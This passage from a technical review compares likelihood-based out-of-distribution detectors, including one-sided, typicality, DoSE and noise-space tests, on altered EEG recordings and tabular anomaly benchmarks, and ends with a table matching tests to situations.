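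The replacements have weaknesses too. In the synthetic sets, the OOD images are ordinary pictures and the in-distribution ones are strange hybrids, the reverse of most real uses. The linear test still scores 0.76 on buses and vending machines, so some low-level differences remain. This test is a good control to run first on any benchmark, since the deep model should be credited only with its improvement over the linear test.

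Whether low-level differences matter depends on the application. Wang and colleagues point out that X-rays from different hospitals can differ in ways that cause errors in a diagnostic model, even though they show the same anatomy. A detector that responds only to texture could suit a hospital's needs.

### Faults in brain recordings

Bomatter and Gouk examined that kind of fault in an EEG study of August 2026, using recordings from two hospitals. TUAB, from Temple University Hospital, covers more than 2,300 people, with recordings labelled normal or abnormal. CAUEEG, from Chung-Ang University Hospital, covers 1,122 people with normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia. Each two-second segment has 3,800 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 image.

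For each hospital, they trained a flow-matching model without using the labels. They then altered the test segments in five ways, at three levels each:

- They raised the sampling rate from 100 Hz to 125, 150 or 200 Hz, which makes the signal look smoother to the model.
- They shuffled 10, 50 or 100 percent of the channels.
- They measured the channels against a different reference, using three schemes.
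- They removed slow activity with a high-pass filter at 2, 4 or 8 Hz.
- They removed fast activity with a low-pass filter at 45, 30 or 15 Hz.

Each detector had to tell the altered segments from the originals. These are AUROCs averaged over the three levels:

| Alteration | TUAB, one-sided | TUAB, typicality | TUAB, DoSE | CAUEEG, one-sided | CAUEEG, typicality | CAUEEG, DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
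| Sampling rate | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Channel order | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Reference | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| High-pass filter | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Low-pass filter | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| All 15 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The one-sided rule does no better than guessing overall, because the alterations shift the likelihood in both directions. The typicality test corrects most of these failures but does slightly worse on other alterations. DoSE improves on typicality's average by 0.02 at one hospital and 0.09 at the other, although the models have the same architecture, so its advantage has to be measured on each data set. The noise-space test averages 0.90 and 0.91 at the two hospitals, but DoSE beats it on six of the 15 CAUEEG alterations.

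Averages don't show how large a fault must be for a detector to flag it. On TUAB, the typicality test detects the 15 Hz low-pass filter but misses the 45 Hz one, and its AUROC at 30 Hz is only 0.649. For high-pass filtering, its AUROC never exceeds 0.59 at either hospital.

As Bomatter and Gouk enlarged the TUAB training set, the one-sided rule got worse at detecting the doubled sampling rate, while the other generative methods generally improved. Adding people helped more than adding the same number of segments from people already included. Among unaltered segments, completely flat ones had the highest likelihoods. If a two-sided test flagged these, the flags would count as false alarms, though a clinic might want to know about a dead channel.

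Natural differences between recordings were harder to interpret. With a model trained on TUAB, DoSE could barely distinguish CAUEEG recordings from TUAB ones (an AUROC below 0.55), but with a model trained on CAUEEG, the AUROC was 0.703. Bomatter and Gouk note that this would be consistent with CAUEEG being a subset of the TUAB distribution, so an asymmetric result doesn't necessarily mean the detector is faulty. In a smaller experiment on imagined hand movements, they trained on recordings from one of nine people. The classifier's accuracy dropped considerably on six of the other eight, and only the noise-space test clearly separated new recordings of the training subject from recordings of the others.

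Four scores taken from the classifier, including its confidence, were mostly close to chance at detecting alterations, though confidence was still useful for finding ordinary segments that the classifier would get wrong. On an equal mix of original segments and copies at double the sampling rate, accuracy after filtering by confidence was 69.3 percent. Filtering by the noise-space test alone gave 80.7 percent, because it rejected nearly all the altered copies, and using both filters gave 84.1 percent. Typicality ranks those copies much less well than the noise-space test does (0.816 against 0.989), so it would give weaker protection.

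### Why tables of data behave differently

*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, February 2026) compares a simple normalizing flow with 13 other detectors on the 47 tables in ADBench, an anomaly-detection benchmark. In each of ten trials, every detector trained on half of the normal rows and then had to separate the rest from the anomalies.

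The one-sided rule had the highest average AUROC of the 14 detectors, at 0.858. It scored below 0.5 only on the tabular data set about yeast, where eight of the other 13 detectors also did. The typicality test, using the same flow, averaged 0.818 and was noticeably better than the one-sided rule only on yeast.

Part of their explanation is that tables have fewer dimensions, with most of those in ADBench having under 100 features. For a perfect model p and anomalies from q, the average log-likelihood of normal rows minus that of anomalies is

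KL(q ‖ p) + H(q) − H(p)

The average log-likelihood of normal data minus that of anomalies is negative only when the anomalies have lower entropy than normal data by more than the KL divergence. If the features are independent and each contributes a similar amount, this gap grows in proportion to the number of features d, while the spread of log-likelihoods grows only as √d.

When the normal data follow a standard Gaussian and the anomalies follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.9, the one-sided AUROC is about 0.34 with 16 features, 0.15 with 100 and practically 0 with 3,072. The failure is milder with fewer features, but the detector still does worse than chance.

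The experiments on images fit this pattern. Kim, Phee and Yoon reduced images to between 30 and 1,024 roughly independent components and trained a flow on them. Going from 1,024 components to 30 raised the AUROC from 0.084 to 0.349 on CIFAR-100 → SVHN and from 0.121 to 0.471 on CelebA → SVHN, still below 0.5 in both cases.

The other part of the explanation is correlation between neighbouring pixels, which have nearly the same values. Researchers had already attributed the failures of flows on images to this. Kim, Phee and Yoon estimated each data set's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data vary. It was at most 2 percent of the number of pixel values for four image data sets, and 39 to 81 percent of the number of features for four example tables. The one-sided rule ranked below second on 28 tables, and in 82 percent of those the intrinsic dimension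 was less than half the number of features. Without the same figure for the other 19 tables, this only suggests that low intrinsic dimension contributes to the rule's failures.

Neither part fully explains why anomalies in tables so rarely have higher likelihoods. These anomalies may more often be scattered values than simplified versions of normal rows. Kim, Phee and Yoon accept that the type of anomaly may contribute.

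A one-sided test is usually enough for ordinary tables. Its margin over typicality may be slightly overstated, because the researchers used the labelled anomalies to choose the flow settings that maximised the one-sided test's average score on these same tables. They also warn that the finding may not extend to genomic data, which can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated features.

Someone who expects out-of-distribution inputs to have low likelihoods, but is not sure, can split the false alarms unevenly, with 0.9 percent on the low side and 0.1 percent on the high side. In the normal model, this split detects 36 percent of inputs shifted two standard deviations toward low likelihood, compared with 37 percent for a one-sided test and 28 percent for an even split. It also detects 14 percent of inputs shifted equally far toward high likelihood.

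### Scans, text and other time series

Evidence from other fields is thinner. In medical imaging, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) cites a comparison by Abdi and colleagues in which, according to its title, typicality "excels likelihood". This agrees with the EEG results. *TS-OOD* (2025) compares eight detectors on time series, but all eight depend on a trained classifier, so the comparison doesn't include typicality or DoSE.

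Kim, Phee and Yoon applied the one-sided rule to numerical representations of text from pretrained networks. Its AUROC ranged from 0.50 on IMDB film reviews to 0.76 on news articles, and it beat the six other deep detectors on most of the text datasets. They did not report typicality results for these datasets, so it is unclear whether a second threshold would help.

### Matching the test to the situation

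The table gives a first test to try in each situation. All of them need thresholds from held-out data.

| Situation | First test to try | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Batches from one source, where a fault affects every input | Batch typicality test | Dependent inputs, and a separate threshold for each batch size |
| Batches in which only a few inputs may be OOD | A single-input test on each | Low detection of small shifts |
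| One input, with only its log-likelihood available | Typicality score | OOD inputs with ordinary likelihoods |
| One input, with access to a flow's noise vector | Noise-space test, with DoSE as a second | Plain backgrounds and reduced contrast |
| One input, with access to the model's gradients | Typicality and the score statistic, combined by Fisher's method | Dependence between the two, and poor results from either alone |
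| Known direction of shift, or an ordinary table with few features | One-sided likelihood test | Shifts in the other direction |
| Suspected but uncertain direction | Two limits with unequal false-alarm rates | Weak detection on the less likely side |
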